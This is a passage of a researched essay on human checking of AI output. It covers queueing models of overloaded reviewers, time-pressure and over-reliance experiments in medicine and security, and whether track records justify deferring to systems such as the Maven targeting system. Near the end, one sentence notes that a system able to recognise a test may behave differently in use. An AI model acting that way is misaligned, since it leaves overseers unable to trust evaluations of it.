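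Here *p*(*r*) is the probability that a case still contains an undetected error after *r* minutes of review, *p*₀ is the probability with no review, and *κ* measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. The floor *f* is the probability that a case contains an error that no amount of review will catch. A reviewer who rereads the same outdated database entry reaches the floor quickly, whereas a new source of evidence can lower *f*.

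To extend the example, suppose 12% of AI outputs are wrong, every 2.5 minutes of checking halves the remaining errors, and enough checking can bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero. A five-minute check then leaves 3% of outputs wrong, the figure used above.

| Length of check | Errors that escape | Average staff time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 6% | 8.5 minutes | 91 minutes |
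| 5 minutes | 3% | 8 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 7.5 minutes | 1.5% | 9 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 0.75% | 10.75 minutes | 76 minutes |

Halving the check from 5 minutes to 2.5 doubles the wait, because more repairs come back. A team that rushes to clear its queue can therefore make it longer. Beyond a certain point, longer checks also lengthen the queue, because they take more time than they save in repairs. The shape of the curve is an assumption, and a real team would have to measure its own by recording review times and tracking which cases fail.

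### Why overloaded reviewers look less closely

So far, every case has had the same check. In practice, an experienced reviewer glances at a case, judges roughly how risky it is, and decides whether to look closely. Bartolucci and Vivo ask how risky a case should seem before the reviewer takes that closer look.

Let *π* be the probability of an error as the reviewer sees it, and *K* the loss if an error escapes. At the start of a check, each minute reduces the expected loss by about *κKπ*. It also costs *θ*, which includes the delay to everyone else in the queue. A check is worth starting only if *κKπ* is greater than *θ*, so the reviewer should look closely when

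*π* > *θ*/(*κK*).

A longer queue raises *θ* and therefore the threshold. In the example, *κ* is about 0.28 per minute, and suppose *K* is 100 minutes of repair. On a quiet day, a minute of checking uses up only that minute, so *θ* is 1 and the threshold is 3.6%. If congestion triples *θ*, the threshold rises to 10.8%. A case with a 10% risk of error would get almost four minutes of checking on the quiet day and none on the busy one.

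Busy periods often bring harder cases as well as more of them. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, arrivals stay constant but more cases look risky. Reviewers need more time, the queue grows, and the threshold for checking a case rises from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers pass more cases unchecked even though more of them need checking.

Even a reviewer with sound judgement and no automation bias (undue faith in the machine) would do the same, so training people to be more sceptical might not help much if the queue stays the same length.

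Whether the choice is right depends on what the reviewer includes in *K*. Someone who counts only the repair work will set the threshold far too high if the error could kill a patient. With a large enough *K*, almost every case deserves a check, however long the queue. But reviewers can see the queue and may never meet the person harmed by a missed error. In fraud and security work, attackers who learn the threshold can also aim just below it. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some checks random.

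### When AI relieves an overloaded team

AI can rescue a team that has more work than it can handle, provided that checking plus expected repair takes less time than doing the case by hand:

*r* + *p*(*r*) × *R* < *T* by hand,

where *R* is the average repair time. How fast the software produces its output does not enter into it. In the example, 5 + 0.03 × 100 = 8 minutes, less than the 10 needed by hand. If 5% of cases came back, the two sides would be equal and AI would bring no relief.

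The team must also use AI on enough of its cases to keep up. Suppose cases now arrive every nine minutes. Working by hand, the team falls another minute behind with every case, and the queue grows without limit. Using AI on half the cases brings the average time per case down to exactly nine minutes, so the team must use it on more than half.

A team that keeps up with its cases may still be too slow. Even if every case goes through AI, the average wait is almost three hours, which might be fine for an insurance claim but too long for a stroke. If cases arrive every eight minutes or faster, the AI-assisted team cannot keep up either.

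AI starts to shorten waits when the caseload is slightly below the level that would overload the manual team. In this example, that point is about one case every 11.1 minutes. The same system can therefore lengthen waits in a quiet department and shorten them in a busy one.

### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that arrivals are independent, but real cases often come in bursts. Bartolucci and Vivo account for this approximately by replacing (1 + *c*²)/2 with (*a*² + *c*²)/2, where *a*² measures how much the gaps between arrivals vary and equals 1 when arrivals are independent. They expect bursts to make AI's disadvantage more severe, but their approximation suggests the opposite. If *a*² is 4, the average wait in the example is about 106 minutes by hand and 68 with AI, because the team using AI is less busy and has more room to absorb a burst. The approximation is rough at these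 workloads, but bursts seem to favour AI when it actually saves staff time.

The assumption that one reviewer handles every case matters even more. With four interchangeable reviewers and four times as many cases, a long repair ties up only one of them, and the average wait is about six minutes with or without AI, according to a standard approximation for queues with several servers. If repairs can safely be interrupted, a single reviewer could also set one aside whenever a new case arrived, which would cut the wait for new cases to under two minutes. The 44-minute wait is therefore most realistic where one scarce specialist handles everything and urgent repairs cannot wait. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that AI might relieve junior staff while overloading the senior people who check their work.

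The most serious limitation for high-stakes decisions is that the model includes an error only if it comes back as work. Unlike faulty code, a wrongful death does not return to be fixed, so the strike on the school in Minab added nothing to the queue of targets awaiting review. If all the errors in the example, which affect 3% of cases, were irreversible, there would be no repairs and the average wait would fall from 44 minutes to under two. Judged by its waiting times, the team would appear to be doing very well, even though at five cases an hour around the clock it would make three or four irreversible mistakes a day. Bartolucci and Vivo warn of a similar problem when errors land on customers or other departments instead of the team that made them.

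## Do people catch wrong AI advice when they are short of time?

People usually catch less wrong AI advice when they are short of time, but the effect is uneven and some experiments don't find it. It seems to depend a good deal on whether someone has already formed a view of the case when the advice arrives. In Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, a reviewer facing a long queue skips checks that would be worth making if the queue were short. Experiments with an on-screen clock can show how time pressure affects the checks people still make.

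### Advice that arrives with the case

The clearest evidence of harm comes from logic puzzles. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Participants used a list of symptoms and a set of rules to work out which medicine treated the most symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A second-best answer earned half marks, so the AI's score was 70%.

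In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. About half saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle. When it ran out, the numbers turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened. Some people saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle, while others saw it only after giving a first answer.

| | Time per puzzle, without and with timer | Score | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
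| No AI | 86 s, 44 s | 66%, 51% | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 76 s, 41 s | 77%, 74% | 41%, 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79 s, 55 s | 79%, 76% | 36%, 44% |

Over-reliance here is the share of flawed recommendations, including second-best ones, that people followed. When the advice came with the puzzle, the timer raised over-reliance by 18 points. The average score fell by only three points, because most recommendations were good and half of the flawed ones still earned half marks. People without AI lost 15 points. The AI does protect people from time pressure, but a manager who looked only at average scores would miss that they had become worse at catching its mistakes.

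In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Over-reliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason for the small difference may be that people who had worked against the timer kept up the same pace after it disappeared. If that happens at work too, a team that usually rushes may not check advice much better when it has more time.

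Professionals show a milder version of the pattern. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology staff, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each person judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, the same images with predictions from a real image-recognition model. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

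The AI reduced the average error in staff estimates from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But one genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so it also matters which side of that threshold an estimate falls on. Wrong predictions moved staff from the correct side to the incorrect one 38 times in 560 assessments, or about 7%. Right predictions moved them the other way 29 times, so the AI reversed slightly more correct calls than incorrect ones.

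The countdown made no difference to how often this happened, with 19 harmful reversals in each half. The average error in those cases rose from 19 points to 28, but with so few cases that could be chance. The evidence is firmer that the staff gave more weight to the AI's number under the countdown. Their reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the number) to 1 (adopting it).

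The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the risk from any one wrong prediction was higher than 7%. But the two readings were two weeks apart, and some of the reversals may be the ordinary inconsistency of people judging the same image twice.

Both experiments fit what psychologists call anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Moving away from that answer takes effort, and a person who runs out of time stops too soon. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2020), people predicted students' performance after seeing an AI's prediction. They moved further from wrong predictions when they had more time.

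### Advice that arrives after a first answer

If anchoring is the explanation, people who have already given an answer should stick to it when rushed, and the AI should influence them less. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found this pattern in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Their participants, who were not experts, did spatial reasoning and counting tasks. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision. The time they had before the first answer also mattered, but its effect depended on the task.

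Swaroop's table fits this less well, since over-reliance rose slightly under the timer even among people who had answered before seeing the AI's advice. But the timer also shortened the time for that first answer, and people may have been less attached to an answer they had rushed.

Sticking to one's own answer partly protects against bad advice, but it also means losing the benefit of good advice. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, saw both effects in a simulation of emergency care for injured children. Thirty-five clinicians listened to spoken reports averaging 91 seconds, and had another 30 seconds to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, a simulated AI system displayed the key findings and made recommendations when the report ended. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of these recommendations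 wrong, and warned the clinicians that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

In a third of the decisions with a recommendation, the clinicians had answered and moved on before it appeared. They switched to a wrong recommendation in only 2 of the 31 cases where it contradicted their correct answer, but they also switched to a correct one in only 15 of the 66 cases where it contradicted their wrong answer. They still got about two thirds of decisions right with the recommendations, compared with about 55% without any AI. The time limit was the same throughout, so we can't tell from this experiment what effect a longer one would have had.

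The timing of the advice also mattered in an experiment on airport security. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. Some worked alone, and others had either a highly reliable aid or a less reliable one. The shorter limit made decisions worse, and the aid reduced this effect only when its advice came after the person's own assessment. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

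Later papers cite this study for findings that seem to conflict. Rosbach and colleagues list it as a case where time pressure reduced reliance on the aid. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, emphasise that participants agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations. Both can be true, because people under time pressure can follow an aid less often and still follow it too often when it is wrong.

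In Swaroop's timed puzzles, asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice took 14 seconds longer than showing the advice straight away, and their scores were only two points higher. People who tended to over-rely on the advice benefited more. On hard puzzles under the timer, they scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. Others did about as well either way. People's over-reliance in the first ten minutes predicted their over-reliance in the next ten, so a system could in principle learn whom to ask for a first answer. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the experiment did not test such a system.

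### What a deadline does to the check

People often hurry more than a deadline requires. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. People working alone are right only about 55% of the time on this task, and half of the AI's advice was wrong. In the timed part, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds, compared with about 30 without a limit, so most of them had time to spare.

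Accuracy fell under the time limit. When time was limited, participants who saw an explanation with the advice accepted less of the advice that could have corrected a mistake, and they kept a correct answer less often when the AI disagreed. These average differences in reliance were not statistically clear, but they suggest that rushing makes people worse at telling good advice from bad, rather than more willing to follow the AI.

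Haduong and Smith also raised the stakes without a time limit, by taking 80 cents from participants for each wrong answer. Participants spent 40% longer on their first judgement, but their accuracy hardly changed. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) likewise found that people deliberated longer when the stakes were higher, but they also tended to follow wrong AI advice more. Extra time and motivation probably help only when people can do something useful with them, such as looking up a booking record, which someone judging a hotel review cannot do.

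More time did help people catch wrong advice in a task where they could check it against the details of a mission. In an experiment reported in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024), participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send. They detected fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

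Fewer studies cover military decisions with graver consequences. In older work by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people matching missiles to missions used the automation more often as time ran short, but did not clearly change their strategy. Salatino and colleagues recently had 36 cadets and officers act as drone operators, with either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly didn't, and 60% of the morally difficult ones. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of time or of AI advice on these choices.

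The paper does report that participants felt slightly less responsible when they had AI advice or the shorter time limit. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75 to 69 with AI advice and from 73 to 71 with the shorter limit. The paper does not give the AI's accuracy or how often people followed its advice, so it is still unclear whether officers who feel slightly less responsible also check less carefully.

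The speed of the AI's answer may also matter. Efendić, Van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people judged an algorithm's prediction to be less accurate when it took longer to arrive, and relied on it less. With human forecasters, they trusted the slower predictions more. People could therefore trust an AI recommendation more just because it arrives instantly.

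### Is the effect of time pressure settled?

Some researchers assume that time pressure makes people rely more on AI, which seems premature. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a new measure of how much people rely on AI and tests it on programmers who have either one hour or four to build a web application. To pass the test, the measure must give higher scores to the programmers with one hour. But Cao's participants relied on the AI less when the final decision was rushed, and Rosbach's pathologists reversed correct judgements just as often with the countdown as without it.

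Time pressure can reduce people's bias against weaker AI advice. In *Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), a master's thesis, 74 people judged patterns resembling QR codes with advice from an AI that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. With enough time, they tended to go against the weaker AI's advice. Time pressure reduced this aversion but did not make people rely more on the stronger AI. If there were only two possible answers, advice that is right 60% of the time is better than guessing, so the rushed participants may have treated it more sensibly.

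### Attention after a run of successes

People also miss errors when nobody is hurrying them. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without looking closely. Some did this deliberately on tasks that mattered little. Others noticed only afterwards, for example when a cited article turned out not to exist. One user said they had checked an agent's work at first, then handed the task over after deciding it was doing a good job. Another said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless."

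The same researchers then gave 36 programmers a series of short tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The programmers failed to fix 43 of 71 such defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but only 35 of the cases produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In one task, for example, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five of the 35 cases with revealing evidence, the programmers did not understand what it meant.

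Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This difference does not prove that more time would have helped them fix the rest, because the fix itself takes time. Practice with feedback may have helped more. After the researchers showed the programmers their results from the first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but chose better what to check.

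A visible failure seemed to make programmers more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had failed its tests, but 1 of 11 when one successful task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a similar result from his own experiments, in which people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers later missed even obvious errors. Bainbridge's plant operators had the same difficulty monitoring a machine that rarely failed.

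### Does expertise help?

Experience helps people catch wrong AI advice, but less than one might hope. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at all three experience levels rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

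In Rosbach's experiment, staff with more experience gave the AI's prediction somewhat less weight. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were unaided. It also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with incorrect output.

The trauma clinicians abandoned a correct answer only twice in 31 chances, which is hard to reconcile with the radiologists' results. The trauma clinicians had usually decided before the recommendation appeared, while the radiologists could see the suggestion as they read the image. That difference in timing would explain much of the gap if anchoring is the main problem. But the tasks differ in other ways, and the radiologists had also just seen the system get ten cases in a row right.

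Evidence from cardiology is more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists assessed patients with help from AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. The researchers conclude that overseeing cardiologists catch most such errors, and that cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% is based on the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any errors they missed.

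### When the pair does worse than its better half

People who never trusted the AI would catch all its errors but gain nothing from it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on how people and AI perform together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation.

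The losses came mainly from tasks in which people had to decide between options, which is what most recommendations involve. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed more promise. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than it at the task, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse, presumably because they could not tell which of its answers to overrule.

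The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources, and they were not clearly faster. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. The physicians had nearly nine minutes per case, so a shortage of time does not explain why they gained so little from the model. Models have improved a great deal since the trial, so ignoring good advice probably does more harm now.

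### From puzzles to professionals

Most experiments that vary time use online workers who have little at stake, no training in the task and no colleague to ask. Everything they need is on the screen. Professionals can often check the advice better, because they know what a suspicious case looks like and can order another test. Their checks also take longer, since a second scan takes more time than rereading a puzzle.

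The AI in these experiments is also wrong unusually often. The share of flawed advice was 25% in the trauma simulation, 40% in the puzzles and 50% for the hotel reviews. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but frequent errors also keep people alert. A hospital's system would hopefully fail much less often, so staff would see long runs of correct answers between failures. If one success is enough to make a programmer less attentive, these experiments may understate how often professionals would miss a rare error.

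Time pressure in clinical work also differs from time pressure in experiments. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists are usually short of time because they have too many cases, rather than because of a countdown. Someone with a backlog can choose which cases to hurry, and may also be tired. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks, where information does not arrive gradually as it does with a patient in the room.

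The effect sizes therefore probably don't transfer to real patients, but people also fail to catch wrong automated advice in real care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

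## Why is a record of past accuracy not enough to follow a system?

People miss a lot of wrong advice and also reject advice that is right. A hospital might therefore do better to simply follow any system with a good enough track record, meaning its accuracy measured on past cases, and the case for doing so is stronger than many professionals would like.

### The case for following the record

Psychologists have compared experts with simple statistical rules for about a century, and the rules have usually done at least as well. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes one of the earliest comparisons. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners a point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men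 with fewer than five.

Burgess also had forecasts from two prison psychiatrists. They were right 85% and 80% of the time when they expected a man to keep to his parole, and 30% and 51% of the time when they expected a violation. Adding up points was right 86% of the time when it predicted that a man would keep to his parole and 51% of the time when it predicted a violation. It also produced a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists marked some as uncertain.

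The psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies like this in a 1954 book, and later reviews support his conclusions. Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. In Recht's summary of their 136 comparisons, the mechanical method was clearly better in 46%, the two were roughly level in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%.

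One objection to always following a formula is that experts notice things it leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the formula. Meehl accepted this, but wanted to know how often experts are right when they think they have found such an exception. If their predictions are less accurate than the formula's when they override it, they should stop overriding it, even when they feel sure.

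Recht thinks the rules do well almost by definition. Suppose a group of patients have identical data and 30% of them relapse. A forecaster with only that data has to give everyone the same probability, *p*. A standard scoring method gives a penalty of (1 − *p*)² for each patient who relapses and *p*² for each one who doesn't, so the average penalty is 0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*², which is lowest when *p* is 0.3, the observed rate. If future patients resemble past ones, no forecaster with only that data, however insightful, will do better than a careful count of past relapses.

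The argument holds only when there is a short list of possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, performance is scored by averages, and the person and the software have the same data. Meehl's comparison no longer applies once a neurologist orders an angiogram, because the scan is evidence the software never had.

### Accuracy or explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, where causal knowledge is often patchy, careful testing is a better guide than an explanation of why something should work. He thinks the many doctors who would still hesitate to follow software that cannot explain its answers have their priorities wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and why lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer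 because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models will lead to more deaths.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends a similar view using reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. You can trust a thermometer without knowing how it works. By the same reasoning, medical staff can be justified in believing that a reliable program's chemotherapy dose is correct, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations solve the problem. The explanation usually comes from a second program, and someone would have to show that it describes the first one correctly.

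Under their version of reliabilism, a good record is not enough. Developers should also compare the program's output with known solutions and experimental data, test whether a result depends on a quirk of the model, and draw on expert judgement.

Rich Caruana and colleagues found that models predicting which pneumonia patients would die rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A doctor who used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed people.

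Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that people could read and correct. London replies that the prediction correctly answered "who dies under normal care?", and that the mistake would be to use it for another question without testing it on that question. I think these views are compatible. A test on the right question would have exposed the danger, but someone first has to suspect that the test is needed, and a readable model helps with that. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments and finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

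### How good does a reviewer have to be?

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and every case has two possible answers. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. Rejecting a wrong one gains a correct decision, and rejecting a right one loses a correct decision. If *d* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of right ones, the reviewer improves on the system only if

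50*d* > 950*f*, or *d*/*f* > 19.

Human review can lower accuracy even when the reviewer catches most of a system's errors. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 decisions, and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong recommendations but also rejects 5% of the right ones. The reviewer fixes 30 decisions and spoils about 48, so accuracy falls from 95% to just over 93%. If the reviewer rejects only 2% of the right ones, that spoils 19 decisions, and accuracy rises to 96.1%.

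For a system with accuracy *a*, the required ratio is *a*/(1 − *a*), which climbs steeply as systems improve.

| System's accuracy | Required ratio *d*/*f* | Right advice that a reviewer who catches 60% of errors can afford to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 15% |
| 95% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.06% |

This condition is met when more than half of the reviewer's rejections are correct. This is Meehl's test for broken legs, and an institution can apply it by logging each rejection and what happened next. With more than two options, the test is harder to pass because the reviewer must also choose the right alternative. If they do so 70% of the time, the required ratio rises from 19 to about 27. Unsurprisingly, adding people tended to make results worse in Vaccaro's pooled experiments when the AI was better than they were.

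So far, both errors have counted equally. If accepting wrong advice costs *K*ₐ and rejecting right advice costs *K*ᵣ, the condition becomes

*d*/*f* > 19 × *K*ᵣ/*K*ₐ.

When accepting wrong advice is ten times as bad as rejecting right advice, the required ratio falls to 1.9. The reviewer who caught 60% of errors and rejected 5% of right advice has a ratio of 12, so their review is now well worth having.

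If a system is right 95% of the time and accepting wrong advice is more than 19 times as bad as rejecting correct advice, rejecting everything does less harm than accepting everything. The sensible default is then to refuse unless a check supports the recommendation. This probably applies to a strike on a fixed building that could wait a day, since a wrong strike may kill families and a wrong refusal only delays the strike by a day. If a missile is incoming, a wrong refusal could be just as deadly as accepting wrong advice, so the reviewer needs much better grounds for overruling the system.

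A system's track record gives its average accuracy over past cases, which may be very different from the chance that the recommendation at hand is right. The argument so far has treated 95% as that chance.

### No failures so far

If a system has handled *n* cases without a failure, its record cannot rule out a true failure rate near 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. With a true failure rate of *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without complications, for example, could still have a complication rate of 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

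A targeting system with no failures in 1,000 cases could likewise have a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 39 wrong strikes in a campaign against 13,000 targets. The military would need 30,000 cases without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. A hospital with ten cases a day would take more than eight years to collect that many, and a single failure would raise the number needed to about 47,000.

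*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies similar reasoning to software that runs continuously. Someone with no prior opinion who watches a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing should give it a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running another *t* hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, they should therefore put the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 at one half.

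A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This is not excessive, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one. But someone relying on test results alone would have to observe a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion without one.

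Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may know that a design is simple or that similar products have worked for years. Littlewood and Strigini show how heavily a claim of high reliability can depend on this prior knowledge. For a team to conclude from a thousand hours of testing that a system's typical time to failure is a million hours, it essentially has to believe that figure before testing starts.

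A repair can introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can give much confidence that it hasn't. AI developers replace their models every few months, and Maven has had dozens of changes since the Minab strike, so much of a system's record may come from versions no longer in use.

### What an average hides

A system that handles 9,900 routine cases with 99.5% accuracy and 100 crises with 60% accuracy would have an overall accuracy of 99.1%. Crises would make up 1% of its cases but about 45% of its errors.

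A reviewer who knows only the system's overall accuracy needs a *d*/*f* ratio of about 110 to improve on it. In a crisis, the ratio needed is only 1.5. Deferring in an emergency could therefore be a mistake even for a reviewer who is right to defer on a normal day, and the overall accuracy figure doesn't show this.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, takes the reliabilist view that an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) ties reliability to a particular task. But the same case can fall under more than one task. A program could be reliable at reading emergency head scans in general but poor at reading those of patients who have had brain surgery. Philosophers call this difficulty for reliabilism the generality problem.

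Narrowing the class helps only up to a point. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in the 1940s that a group's reoffending rate is not any individual's chance of reoffending. Recht contrasts this with the epidemiologist Bradford Hill's reply that if every patient is unique, a doctor's past experience is useless too. Someone has to choose classes that are narrow enough to be relevant and wide enough to contain data. The 60% figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way if it comes from 100 crises, and by about 30 if it comes from ten.

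### Alarms for rare events

A detector can have an excellent record and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 99% of attacks on a computer network and correctly passes 99% of harmless events, and that one event in 10,000 is an attack. Here is what happens over a million events:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 harmless events | 9,999 | 989,901 |

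Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. The detector's overall accuracy is 99%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%, so overall accuracy is nearly useless here.

The alarms are still useful. Each one raises the chance of an attack from 0.01% to about 1%, which justifies a closer look but not shutting down the network. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, an event that sets off both has about a 50% chance of being an attack. If a third such test also flags the event, the chance rises to 99%. Running the first detector again, or running a copy of it, would add almost no information.

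### When conditions change

A record can also go out of date because the cases a system is now used on may differ from those it was measured on, which is called distribution shift. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years.

Maven's published accuracy figures are dated, but they clearly show that a system's accuracy can drop when conditions change. According to Military Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, adds that the training data came disproportionately from deserts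 and that performance dropped elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on Maven, mentions that the system struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

Maven has improved since its early days, when more than half of its detections in Somalia were wrong (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a dramatic improvement since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no new accuracy figure. Its main evidence from those exercises is that about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war, which measures productivity. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

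A system's own confidence may not reveal the problem. Military Times also describes an experimental US Air Force targeting system that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. The general who disclosed this in 2021 attributed the errors to training on the wrong data.

Unlike the weather, an enemy tries to fool the system, so past accuracy may not last. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives, where nobody is hiding. Fraudsters and hackers adapt in the same way, and the more an institution relies on a system, the more they gain from learning what it misses. A system that can recognise a test may also behave differently in use, which would make its test results a poor guide.

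### Outcomes nobody sees

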